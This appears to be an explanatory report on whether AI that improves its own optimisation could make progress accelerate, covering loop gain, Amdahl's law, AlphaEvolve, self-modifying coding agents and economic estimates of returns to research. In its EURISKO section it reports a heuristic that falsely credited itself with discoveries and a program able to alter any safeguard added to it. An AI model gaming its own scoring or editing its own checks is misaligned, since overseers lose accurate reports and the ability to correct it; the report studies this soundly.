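# Whether AI That Speeds Up Its Own Optimisation Could Make Progress Accelerate, and How Measured Speedups Would Show It

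## The idea of a method that improves itself

Optimisation, in computing, means getting a program to reach the same result with less time, memory or money. Building artificial intelligence (AI) systems involves optimisation, and AI systems now do some of it. Toby Ord (2026) gives examples in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: in 2016 researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, in 2022 they used it to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, and by 2026 they were using it to write code for new AI systems and run experiments on how to improve them. This work produces better AI, which may then do the same work better.

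Suppose a company needs 100 days to train a new AI system, which means running a long computation in which the system learns from data. The company's existing AI system rewrites the training code, and the same run now takes 50 days. The next system arrives sooner and is a better programmer, so the company gives it the same job. If it halves the time again, and its successor does the same, new systems arrive at ever shorter intervals and progress accelerates. But the first rewrite may have removed most of the waste, so that the new system finds only another day or two to save. Every later run then takes a little under 50 days, and the company works faster than it used to but no longer speeds up.

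People have argued since the 1960s about which of these outcomes to expect. The argument needs a few exact terms.

### Measuring an improvement

A speedup is the old running time divided by the new one for the same result, so going from 100 days to 50 is a speedup of 2x. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability, so it doubles when that amount halves. A speedup can occur without any gain in algorithmic efficiency. For example, a company that rents twice as many chips may train its system in half the time, but the training still takes as much computation as before.

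*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a language model to the accuracy of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Spread evenly, that is about 2.5x a year. The paper adds that a fuller account would also consider what the models can do in practice, and whether an improvement is worth as much in a small model as in a large one.

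A gain of 2.5x every year is fast, but it is not acceleration in the sense used here. An example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, helps show why. It comes from a 2008 blog debate later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). A bond pays its owner $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received rises by $10 every year. If the owner uses it to buy more bonds, the interest earns interest. The table uses a $100 bond and adds a third case, an imaginary bond whose interest rate rises as the holding grows.

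| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bond plus interest taken out) | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | Falls: 10%, 9.1%, 8.3% |
| Exponential (interest reinvested) | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | Constant: 10% |
| Faster than exponential (rate rises too) | 100 | 110 | 132 | 185 | Rises: 10%, 20%, 40% |

The exponential series accelerates in the everyday sense, because its yearly gain rises from $10 to $11 to $12, but its growth rate never changes. Algorithmic efficiency that triples every year also has a constant growth rate, however steep the graph looks. Acceleration would mean that the growth rate itself rises, with efficiency tripling one year, quadrupling the next, and growing faster still after that.

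Reinvested interest is a simple feedback loop, an arrangement in which an output of a process becomes an input to its next round. Which row of the table such a process follows depends on how strongly the output responds to the input. Economists express this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. With an elasticity of one half, 10 per cent more input brings about 5 per cent more output. If the owner spends the interest, the yearly payment stays at $10 whatever the running total, so the elasticity is zero. If the owner reinvests it, 10 per cent more bonds pay 10 per cent more interest, so the elasticity is one and growth is exponential. The growth rate climbs only when the elasticity is above one, and growth equations for AI have the same threshold.

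### What a better method makes better

A company can put a better method to three uses, and they differ in how much they contribute to the next improvement.

An optimisation found by AI can improve the product. New code that halves a finished chatbot's response time pleases its users, but it brings the next discovery closer only indirectly, for instance if extra revenue pays for more chips.

Training code that runs twice as fast can speed up research by letting researchers try twice as many ideas on the same machines. The ideas are still the same sort as before, and the gain is small if the researchers were mostly waiting for something other than their experiments.

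AI can also raise the quality of research. If a system picks more promising experiments, or better identifies why one failed, each experiment produces more progress.

Much recent theory concerns the quantity of AI research labour rather than its quality. Ord explains that economists often assume an AI system that already does research as well as a person, then ask what happens as it needs less compute to run. A fixed stock of chips can then run more copies, which look for further efficiency gains. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He regards it as a lower bound on what might happen, because the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent. The bound applies only once an AI system can do a researcher's job.

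### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The idea that machines might improve the designing of machines goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in a few short steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
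2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

Granted the definition, the first three steps are sound, but the fourth does not follow from the third without further assumptions. One unstated assumption, which Ord points out, is that the process repeats, with each better machine designing a better one still. But repetition alone is not enough. For example, the first machine might score 100 on some scale of design ability and build one that scores 110. The next two might score 115 and 117.5, with each gain half the one before. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good said,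 but none reaches 120.

Good's argument therefore needs a further premise, that each better designer finds the next improvement no harder to reach than its predecessor found the last. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated a version of this premise, which he called the "proportionality thesis" and which Cunningham (2026) quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is an elasticity of one. A designer that is 10 per cent better produces a successor that is 10 per cent better again, so ability rises from 100 to 110, 121 and 133. With an elasticity of one half, the successive gains are about 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent, and ability levels off about 21 per cent above where it began.

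Even the proportionality thesis, then, yields only a constant growth rate from one generation to the next. For the growth rate to rise over calendar time, either the elasticity must exceed one or the generations must get shorter. Good skips over these conditions when he writes "unquestionably". Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection from economics, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other necessary input limits the process.

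### How Yudkowsky extended it

Cunningham and colleagues credit Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008 with popularising, and perhaps coining, the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Good's machine builds another machine, whereas Yudkowsky imagined a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. In a passage that Cunningham quotes, he expected self-modification to have its larger consequences only after the system had reached general intelligence.

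Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, reprinted in the debate with the economist Robin Hanson, explains what is special about self-modification. A bridge, he wrote, depends on a chain of earlier achievements. Natural selection produced human brains, people with those brains developed science, science gave them a theory of gravity, and engineers used the theory to design the bridge. People have improved every link except the first, the brain. Farming and science made human societies far more capable of discovery, but nobody used them to rewire the brain. Suppose an AI system is asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming job, but if the system stores its own memories with the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself and so change how it works. Yudkowsky wanted a term narrow enough to cover this and exclude the invention of farming.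 He expected this kind of change to produce a jump in capability over weeks or hours.

This gives Good's argument a mechanism. It does not establish the hidden premise, since each rewrite may still be harder than the last. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treated that as an open question about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on *k*, the average number of further neutrons each neutron produced. If *k* is below one, the reaction levels off. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. Yudkowsky meant the comparison only to clarify the question.

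He then gave the reasoning behind three possible answers for AI:

- A value below one gives an "intelligence fizzle". In many problems each equal step forward takes exponentially more computing power, and researchers quickly exhaust the easy discoveries.
- A value slightly above one gives an "intelligence combustion". The world economy is already full of clever people who reinvest what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would raise the growth rate gradually, as it took over more of the work.
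- A value well above one gives the "intelligence explosion", the outcome Yudkowsky himself defended. Human evolution did not take ten times longer with each advance in intelligence, as it should have if better brains were exponentially harder to find. In the 2008 essay he added that human brains are only about three times too large for a primate of human size.

None of this evidence closely matches the case of an AI that speeds up its own optimisation. The economic record covers a period when no researcher could edit the mind that did the research. The evolutionary record concerns a blind search through possible brains, and the search for faster training code may go quite differently. Yudkowsky called his own summary of human evolution "incredibly oversimplified". The two records do show that diminishing returns are not universal but can't be safely ignored, so the answer for AI has to come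 from measurements of AI.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Such measurements need a definition of what to look for, but the usual term, "recursive self-improvement", has several meanings. Cunningham collected definitions from 1965 to 2026 and found that this term caught on, while most others were coined once and never reused. A note for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorts the meanings of "recursive self-improvement" by how much feedback each requires. The note shares two authors with the economics paper.

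The broadest use of the term covers any feedback from AI models' capabilities to the improvement of AI models. The note attributes this use to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and to Elon Musk, among others. Ord deliberately adopts it, so his definition includes cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly run out.

A stricter use requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The note's example is the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

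Other definitions require full autonomy. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement means an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and that "we are not there yet". Besides this "maximalist" version, Clark has written of a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies see a compounding speedup in their own productivity.

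Whether a laboratory has recursive self-improvement depends on the definition used. If AI assistants double every researcher's output once and progress then continues at a constant growth rate, the laboratory meets only the broad definition. If AI runs the laboratory without people, but discoveries get harder as fast as the AI gets better, it meets Favaro and Clark's definition but not Lambert's. The reverse is true if people still choose every project but the growth rate keeps rising. The definition would also determine which companies a law covers. Ord thinks the process could be dangerous enough to warrant legislation restricting it, and a law that used his own broad definition would apply to any AI company whose engineers use a coding assistant.

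Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid using the term in a technical sense. They observe that its broadest meaning fits almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Its narrowest meaning directs attention to full automation, which some writers have wrongly taken to guarantee acceleration. They ask instead whether AI shows "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems are enough to make progress in AI capabilities accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing hardware. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects that to happen literally.

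The condition about outside inputs matters because those inputs have been growing quickly. By estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the computation used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Capabilities could improve faster just because companies bought more chips and hired more people. Since no company holds these inputs constant, researchers can't tell from the pace of new releases whether an acceleration sustains itself. They have to estimate how strongly each link in the loop responds to the one before and work out what would happen if the inputs stopped growing. The answer can also change over time, because these elasticities can fall as one part of the process reaches a limit, so an acceleration that sustains itself for a while may turn out to be a growth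 spurt.

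## What happens when an optimiser is applied to itself

A compiler translates code written by people into instructions that a processor can run. An optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions so that the finished program runs faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, an engineer can run it on its own source code to make it faster. *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses this example to explain why a faster optimiser need not be a better one, so repeating the process need not keep improving the compiler.

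Suppose the compiler takes ten minutes to compile its own source code, and this first pass produces a new copy that can do the same job in eight. When the engineer runs the new copy on the same source code, it finishes two minutes sooner but produces a file identical to the one from the first pass. An optimising compiler can change how quickly a program runs but must not change what it does, so the new copy applies the same optimisations as the old one and emits the same code. A third pass would also take eight minutes.

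To get further, the engineer has to change how the compiler chooses its optimisations. Some choices, such as the order of instructions, are too hard to solve exactly, so compiler writers rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb. MIT CSAIL's *Meta Optimization* project used machine learning to search for better heuristics automatically. A compiler with a better heuristic produces faster code for every program, including itself. The feedback is still weak, because the heuristic came from a separate search program, and recompiling that program only makes the search run faster.

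Running faster helps an optimiser when its time is limited. Yudkowsky considered a compiler with so many possible optimisations to try that it stops at a deadline and uses whatever it has found. A faster copy can try more of them before the deadline, so it produces better code. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20 per cent faster and gains are proportional to the amount of searching, an assumption Yudkowsky called unrealistic. The next copy is then 24 per cent faster than the original, the one after that is 24.8 per cent faster, and the total speedup levels off at 25 per cent. The compiler improves its ability to improve itself, but most of the speedup comes from the first pass.

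### Loop gain

In that example, a gain of 20 percentage points leads to further gains of 4, then 0.8, then 0.16 points, each a fifth of the one before. This fraction is the loop gain, *k*, which is the size of an improvement divided by the size of the one that caused it. It corresponds to the *k* of Fermi's reactor. The compiler with a deadline has a loop gain of 0.2, and the ordinary compiler has a loop gain of zero.

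If the first improvement has size *g*, the second has size *gk*, the third *gk*², and so on. The total effect is

T = g + gk + gk² + gk³ + ...

Multiplying T by *k* gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting one from the other leaves T − kT = g, and so

T = g/(1 − k).

This gives 20/(1 − 0.2) = 25 for the compiler with a deadline, as before. The table shows the formula's results for three other values, and its last column gives the number of improvements, including the first, needed to reach nine tenths of the total.

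| Loop gain *k* | Total effect | If the first improvement is 1% | Improvements to reach nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11*g* | 1.11% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2*g* | 2% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10*g* | 10% | 22 |

The formula holds only when *k* is below one, because otherwise the terms don't shrink towards zero. When *k* equals one, every round adds another *g* and the total grows without limit. When *k* is above one, each round adds more than the last.

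The series counts only the gains that follow from a single improvement. It leaves out continuing research, which keeps producing new improvements, though each may be harder to find than the last. It also leaves out how long each round takes and treats *k* as constant, although *k* need not stay constant in a real process.

*Recursive Self-Improvement*, a December 2008 post by Yudkowsky, argues that a process applied to itself should either flatline or explode. In a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum, he said a gradual outcome would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". The formula partly supports him, because a large but finite effect needs a loop gain between 0.5 and 1. A loop gain of 0.5 or less at most doubles the original improvement, and a loop gain of 1 or more removes the limit. But the range in between is not very narrow. Loop gains from 0.5 to 0.99 multiply the original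 improvement by 2 to 100, and nothing in the arithmetic makes these values less likely than others.

### EURISKO, a program that revised its own heuristics

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on a program that, unlike a compiler, could change its own heuristics. His earlier program, AM, had produced mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code, but it ran into trouble because it could not find new heuristics for the areas it opened up. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) described a successor that stored heuristics in the same form as everything else it worked on, so that one heuristic could alter or replace another. The program also gave each heuristic a score of up to 1,000 for how useful it had been.

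In an example Lenat gave, one of EURISKO's heuristics was to generalise any rule that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to a rule called H12 by replacing the "and" that joined some of the rule's conditions with "or". The new version passed its preliminary test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then generated several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent. The failed attempt at self-improvement thus improved later attempts, which repeated passes through an ordinary compiler cannot do.

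EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game whose players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet. But Lenat had gone through the results every morning, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit. He was part of the loop, so the victories don't show the loop gain of the program alone.

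EURISKO's results were weaker in other fields. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts. Two hundred proved interesting, and 11 of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to the branches of mathematics it was studying.

Lenat had hoped that EURISKO could usefully modify the code that selected its tasks, but this always caused bugs. One new heuristic quickly earned a score of almost 1,000. Lenat eventually found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture. Heuristics could alter any safeguard he added, so he finally put a small part of the code where the program could not change it.

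According to Yudkowsky, EURISKO "ran out of steam" because its self-improvements led to too few further ones. In this report's terms, its loop gain was below one. He blamed a lack of "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search. EURISKO made its changes blindly or by simple rules.

Lenat's 1983 paper is more optimistic about EURISKO, but its account of AM suggests a more specific mechanism. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines of code to half a page. Simple changes to a short definition often produced something useful, but changes to a long one rarely did. Early versions of EURISKO had the same trouble with heuristics longer than a page, until Lenat broke them into pieces of about three lines. Each success therefore made the next one harder unless somebody found a better way to write the ideas.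 Outsiders could not check either explanation against the program for decades, because the code and technical specifications came out only after Lenat died in 2023, according to the forum LessWrong.

### Amdahl's law and AlphaEvolve

A loop can also be weak because the part it improves isn't what limits the process. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another 2008 post, Yudkowsky proposed testing for this by giving a process a better version of its own product and seeing how much it speeds up. Chip engineers design chips on computers, so he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about their design. Chip power was then doubling roughly every 18 months. Yudkowsky guessed that the better computers might cut this to 17 months, since computing power was not what limited the engineers. He admitted that he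 didn't work at Intel, and one commenter objected that modern chip design depends on simulations too large for old computers.

He then imagined engineers who were themselves software running on the chips they designed. After six doublings in chip speed, these engineers would work 64 times as fast. An AI system is also software, but it may have to wait for experiments, training runs and people. How closely it resembles these engineers therefore depends on how much of the whole process its improvements affect.

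Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. Suppose that one routine accounts for 20 days of a 100-day training run, and an engineer makes it ten times as fast. The routine now takes 2 days and the whole run 82, so the overall speedup is only 1.22x. If the routine took no time at all, the run would still last 80 days, a speedup of 1.25x. In general, if a part takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

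overall speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

However large *s* becomes, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that uses Gemini language models to write and improve algorithms, and that has made the training of its own underlying models more efficient. The models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and the system selects earlier programs to include in the next request to the models. One task was to speed up a kernel (a small routine that a chip runs over and over) that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split each multiplication into smaller ones, which sped up the kernel by 23 per cent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

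The two percentages give a rough estimate of the kernel's share of the training time. If the kernel's running time fell by 23 per cent, its share was 1/23, or about 4.3 per cent. If the kernel instead became 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by 18.7 per cent, and its share was about 5.3 per cent. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov spoke of optimising the "practical running time" by 23 per cent, which favours the lower figure. The saving of 1 per cent is probably rounded, so the true share could be between about 2 and 8 per cent.

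If a training run used to last 100 days and now lasts 99, even reducing this kernel's running time to zero would save only another three or four days, on the central estimates. To save more, AlphaEvolve would have to improve other parts of the training process.

The further gain from feeding this saving back into AlphaEvolve is even smaller. The calculation assumes, as Yudkowsky did for his compiler, that the improvement a system finds is proportional to its speed. It also assumes, generously, that training Gemini 1 per cent faster makes AlphaEvolve 1 per cent faster. The next round then finds a saving 1 per cent larger than it otherwise would, which adds 0.01 percentage points. The loop gain is therefore 0.01 and the total effect is 1.0101 per cent. Twenty similar savings across the training code would raise the loop gain to about 0.2, the same as for the compiler with a deadline.

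This calculation covers only one way AlphaEvolve's discoveries could improve AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the engineering time for optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, and that another of its algorithms recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Researchers could use the saved time and computing power to build a more capable Gemini, and DeepMind expected AlphaEvolve to improve as the underlying models got better at coding. This could matter far more than the saving in training time, but the company gave no figure for how much AlphaEvolve's discoveries had improved it.

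### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve did not change its own code when it worked on the kernel. Other researchers have built coding agents that edit their own code directly. A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model tools, controls what it sees and runs its commands.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a theoretical "Gödel machine" that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach for any realistic AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. They started with one simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Their system then repeated four steps:

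1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own performance on a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The archive also keeps agents with mediocre scores, because a feature that helps little at first may become useful when combined with a later one.

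After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can resolve problems in existing Python projects, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes to the agent included better editing tools and ways of managing long texts.

These gains alone don't show that the loop mattered, since an agent that never changed might have found the same features. The researchers therefore ran one version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and another without the archive. The full system beat both. The first comparison is stronger evidence for the loop, because it suggests that better agents were also better at making further changes. But the system measured skill at self-modification only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with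 a higher coding score would also be better at rewriting itself, because rewriting itself is a coding task.

Later systems follow the same general approach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine. This system guides its search by how productive an agent's whole clade (the agent and all its descendants) is at self-improvement, so it does not have to rely on the agent's own coding score. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) added another system for self-improving coding agents.

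Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents alter the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive, or the language model, which was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every self-modification step. Keeping the procedure fixed helps prevent the problem Lenat found when a heuristic began to credit itself with discoveries it had not made. The fixed model is the more serious limit. Better tools can help a model use its abilities, for instance by showing it the right file or giving it a second attempt, but every idea and line of code still comes from the model.

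For example, a model might be able to solve at most 60 of 100 tasks, however good the surrounding program is. The first version of the agent solves 20. The agent's first rewrite of itself adds 20 more, and each later rewrite adds half as many as the one before, which is a loop gain of 0.5. The score goes from 20 to 40, 50 and 55, and approaches 60.

A better model would raise this ceiling. Zhang and colleagues found that the features their system had developed also helped agents that used other models, so those features would still be useful when a new model came out. But somebody would have to train that model outside the loop. The researchers suggested that future agents might rewrite their own training code and train the new model themselves, but did not try this because it takes so much computation.

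## When growing knowledge makes progress accelerate

A coding agent that improves its own tools still depends on a language model, and better models come from research. Research has its own feedback loop, in which each discovery gives researchers something to build on but leaves one fewer easy discovery to make. Economists model the balance between these effects with a standard equation, which gives a condition under which progress would accelerate if AI systems did the research.

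### Measuring the growth of knowledge

The equation needs a measure of knowledge, and different measures give very different growth rates. Scientific publications are easy to count, and their number has grown exponentially for decades. But a count weights minor and major results equally, and it may depend more on how many scientists there are than on how much they discover.

Economists more often measure knowledge by its effect on production. They use total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI report that it grew by an average of 1.41 per cent a year in the United States from 1948 to 2014. At that rate it doubles in about 50 years. Algorithmic efficiency grows much faster. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, it triples every year, so it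 doubles in less than eight months.

Nobody observes productivity directly, so estimates of its growth depend on how economists calculate it. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of China's productivity growth between 1978 and 2004. One is 3.6 per cent a year. The other is roughly zero because it starts from a higher figure for Chinese output in 1978.

The choice of scale can change the shape of a progress curve. Chess players and chess programs have Elo ratings, which rise as they win more games. For the open-source program Stockfish, a gain of about 99 Elo points is equivalent to doubling its computing power. If its developers add 99 points every year, the rating grows linearly while the program's efficiency grows exponentially. Efficiency is the more useful scale for studying feedback, because when an AI's efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

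### Rising effort for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compared technological growth with the research effort behind it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the density of computer chips doubles about every two years. The industry kept up this pace for decades, but by the end it needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

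They found a similar pattern in the whole US economy. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education. By this measure, research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014, or nearly thirtyfold, while total factor productivity rose only about 2.5-fold.

In both cases, each researcher thus contributed less to growth over time, but the gain from each doubling of research effort was very different. Over 40 years, Moore's law gives 20 doublings of chip density. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, so each doubling of effort came with nearly five doublings of density. For the US economy, dividing 1.41 by 5.15 gives about 0.27 doublings of productivity for each doubling of effort. Bloom and his co-authors used a slightly different method and got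 0.32. Whether a feedback loop would accelerate therefore depends on how much harder ideas are getting to find, not just on whether they are getting harder to find.

The US figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed them and could not rule out, at the usual levels of statistical significance, that measured research effort had no influence on productivity. Research effort and productivity both rise so steadily that it is hard to tell whether one drives the other. The belief that more researchers produced the growth therefore has to rest mainly on other reasons.

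### Jones's equation

Jones had published the equation for this kind of growth in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, such as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

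The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect economists call "fishing out". If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep *A* growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is 0.5, the growth rate with the same number of researchers falls by 29 per cent every time *A* doubles.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). For this to stay constant while *A* rises, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. That happens when λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*, or

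(growth rate of *A*)/(growth rate of *L*) = λ/β.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so either can be used to calculate the ratio.

In Jones's model, technology keeps growing exponentially because the number of researchers does. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. This may be because better technology supported more people, who in turn had more ideas. Richer societies now tend to have fewer children, so this loop no longer works the same way. AI could restore it if a gain in efficiency produced more researchers.

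### Putting AI labour into the equation

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, *C*. The amount of research labour then rises in step with their efficiency:

L = C·A.

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

The exponent 1+λ−β is the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to efficiency, and this elasticity must be above 1 for the growth rate to rise. Progress at fixed computing power therefore accelerates exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when the returns to research, λ/β, exceed 1. The extra AI labour then more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

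In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, it takes 1.07 times as long. The table gives the results when the first doubling takes a year, and adds a case in which a fixed number of people do the research.

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 11th | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
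|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour, λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 12 months | 11.2 months | 10.4 months | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| AI labour, λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 | 12 months | 12.9 months | 13.8 months | 24 months | 14 years |
| Fixed human labour, β = 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 32 years | 75 years |

The first two cases lie on opposite sides of the threshold, but they take years to look very different. Progress in both is far faster than in the case with human researchers. Even a feedback loop that eventually fades can first produce a great deal of progress.

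The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates but not how sharply. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, the returns to research are 1.2, the same as in the first row, but each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last.

In the accelerating case, the doubling times form a series like the one for loop gain, 12 + 11.2 + 10.4 and so on, which adds up to 12/(1 − 0.933), or about 179 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore happen in just under 15 years in the model, so efficiency reaches infinity on a definite date.

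Researchers who use such models expect them to fail before growth becomes infinite. By the time a doubling took one day, the AI systems would have to be more than 10^25 times as efficient as at the start, and they would probably have hit some limit. Ord compares this with exponential growth, which often describes the early part of a process well even though the process later levels off. Whether growth reaches infinity also depends on the choice of equation. He shows that if the speed of improvement were proportional to *A* log *A*, growth would outpace any exponential but never reach infinity. The doublings can also keep getting shorter only if each turn of the feedback loop does too.

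The letter *r* has different meanings in these models. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β, whereas Erdil and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β. Acceleration begins at *r* = 1 in both notations, but other values don't match. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.2, *r* is 1.6 in Ord's notation and 4 in theirs. Published estimates of the returns to research refer to the ratio.

### Estimates from chess and other software

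The easiest way to estimate the returns to research is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The chess engine Stockfish is a good test of this shortcut because its developers publish unusually detailed records. Erdil and colleagues converted its Elo ratings into a measure of efficiency, with 255 data points between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, where developers try out proposed changes.

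Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the shortcut gives returns of about 2.4. The researchers then fitted Jones's equation to the whole series, allowing for random variation and for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began evaluating positions with a neural network. Their best estimates were 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, which gives returns of only 0.825. The shortcut is reliable once efficiency and effort are both growing at steady exponential rates, but it can be misleading before then if λ is small.

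With these values, AI labour would not be enough to make Stockfish's progress accelerate, and each doubling would take about 6 per cent longer than the last. But the standard error is 0.15, so a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1 includes the threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work, calls the chess result weak evidence against a runaway process.

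For four other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on each subject. Since one growth rate can't determine all the unknowns in Jones's equation, they began with a very wide range of possible values and used the data to narrow it.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Returns to research (median) | 90% range |
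|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning under constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but every range except the one for SAT solvers includes values below 1, and the SAT solver data are particularly thin. Erdil and colleagues derived the doubling time by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a paper's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result than to any of these four because the chess data are the best.

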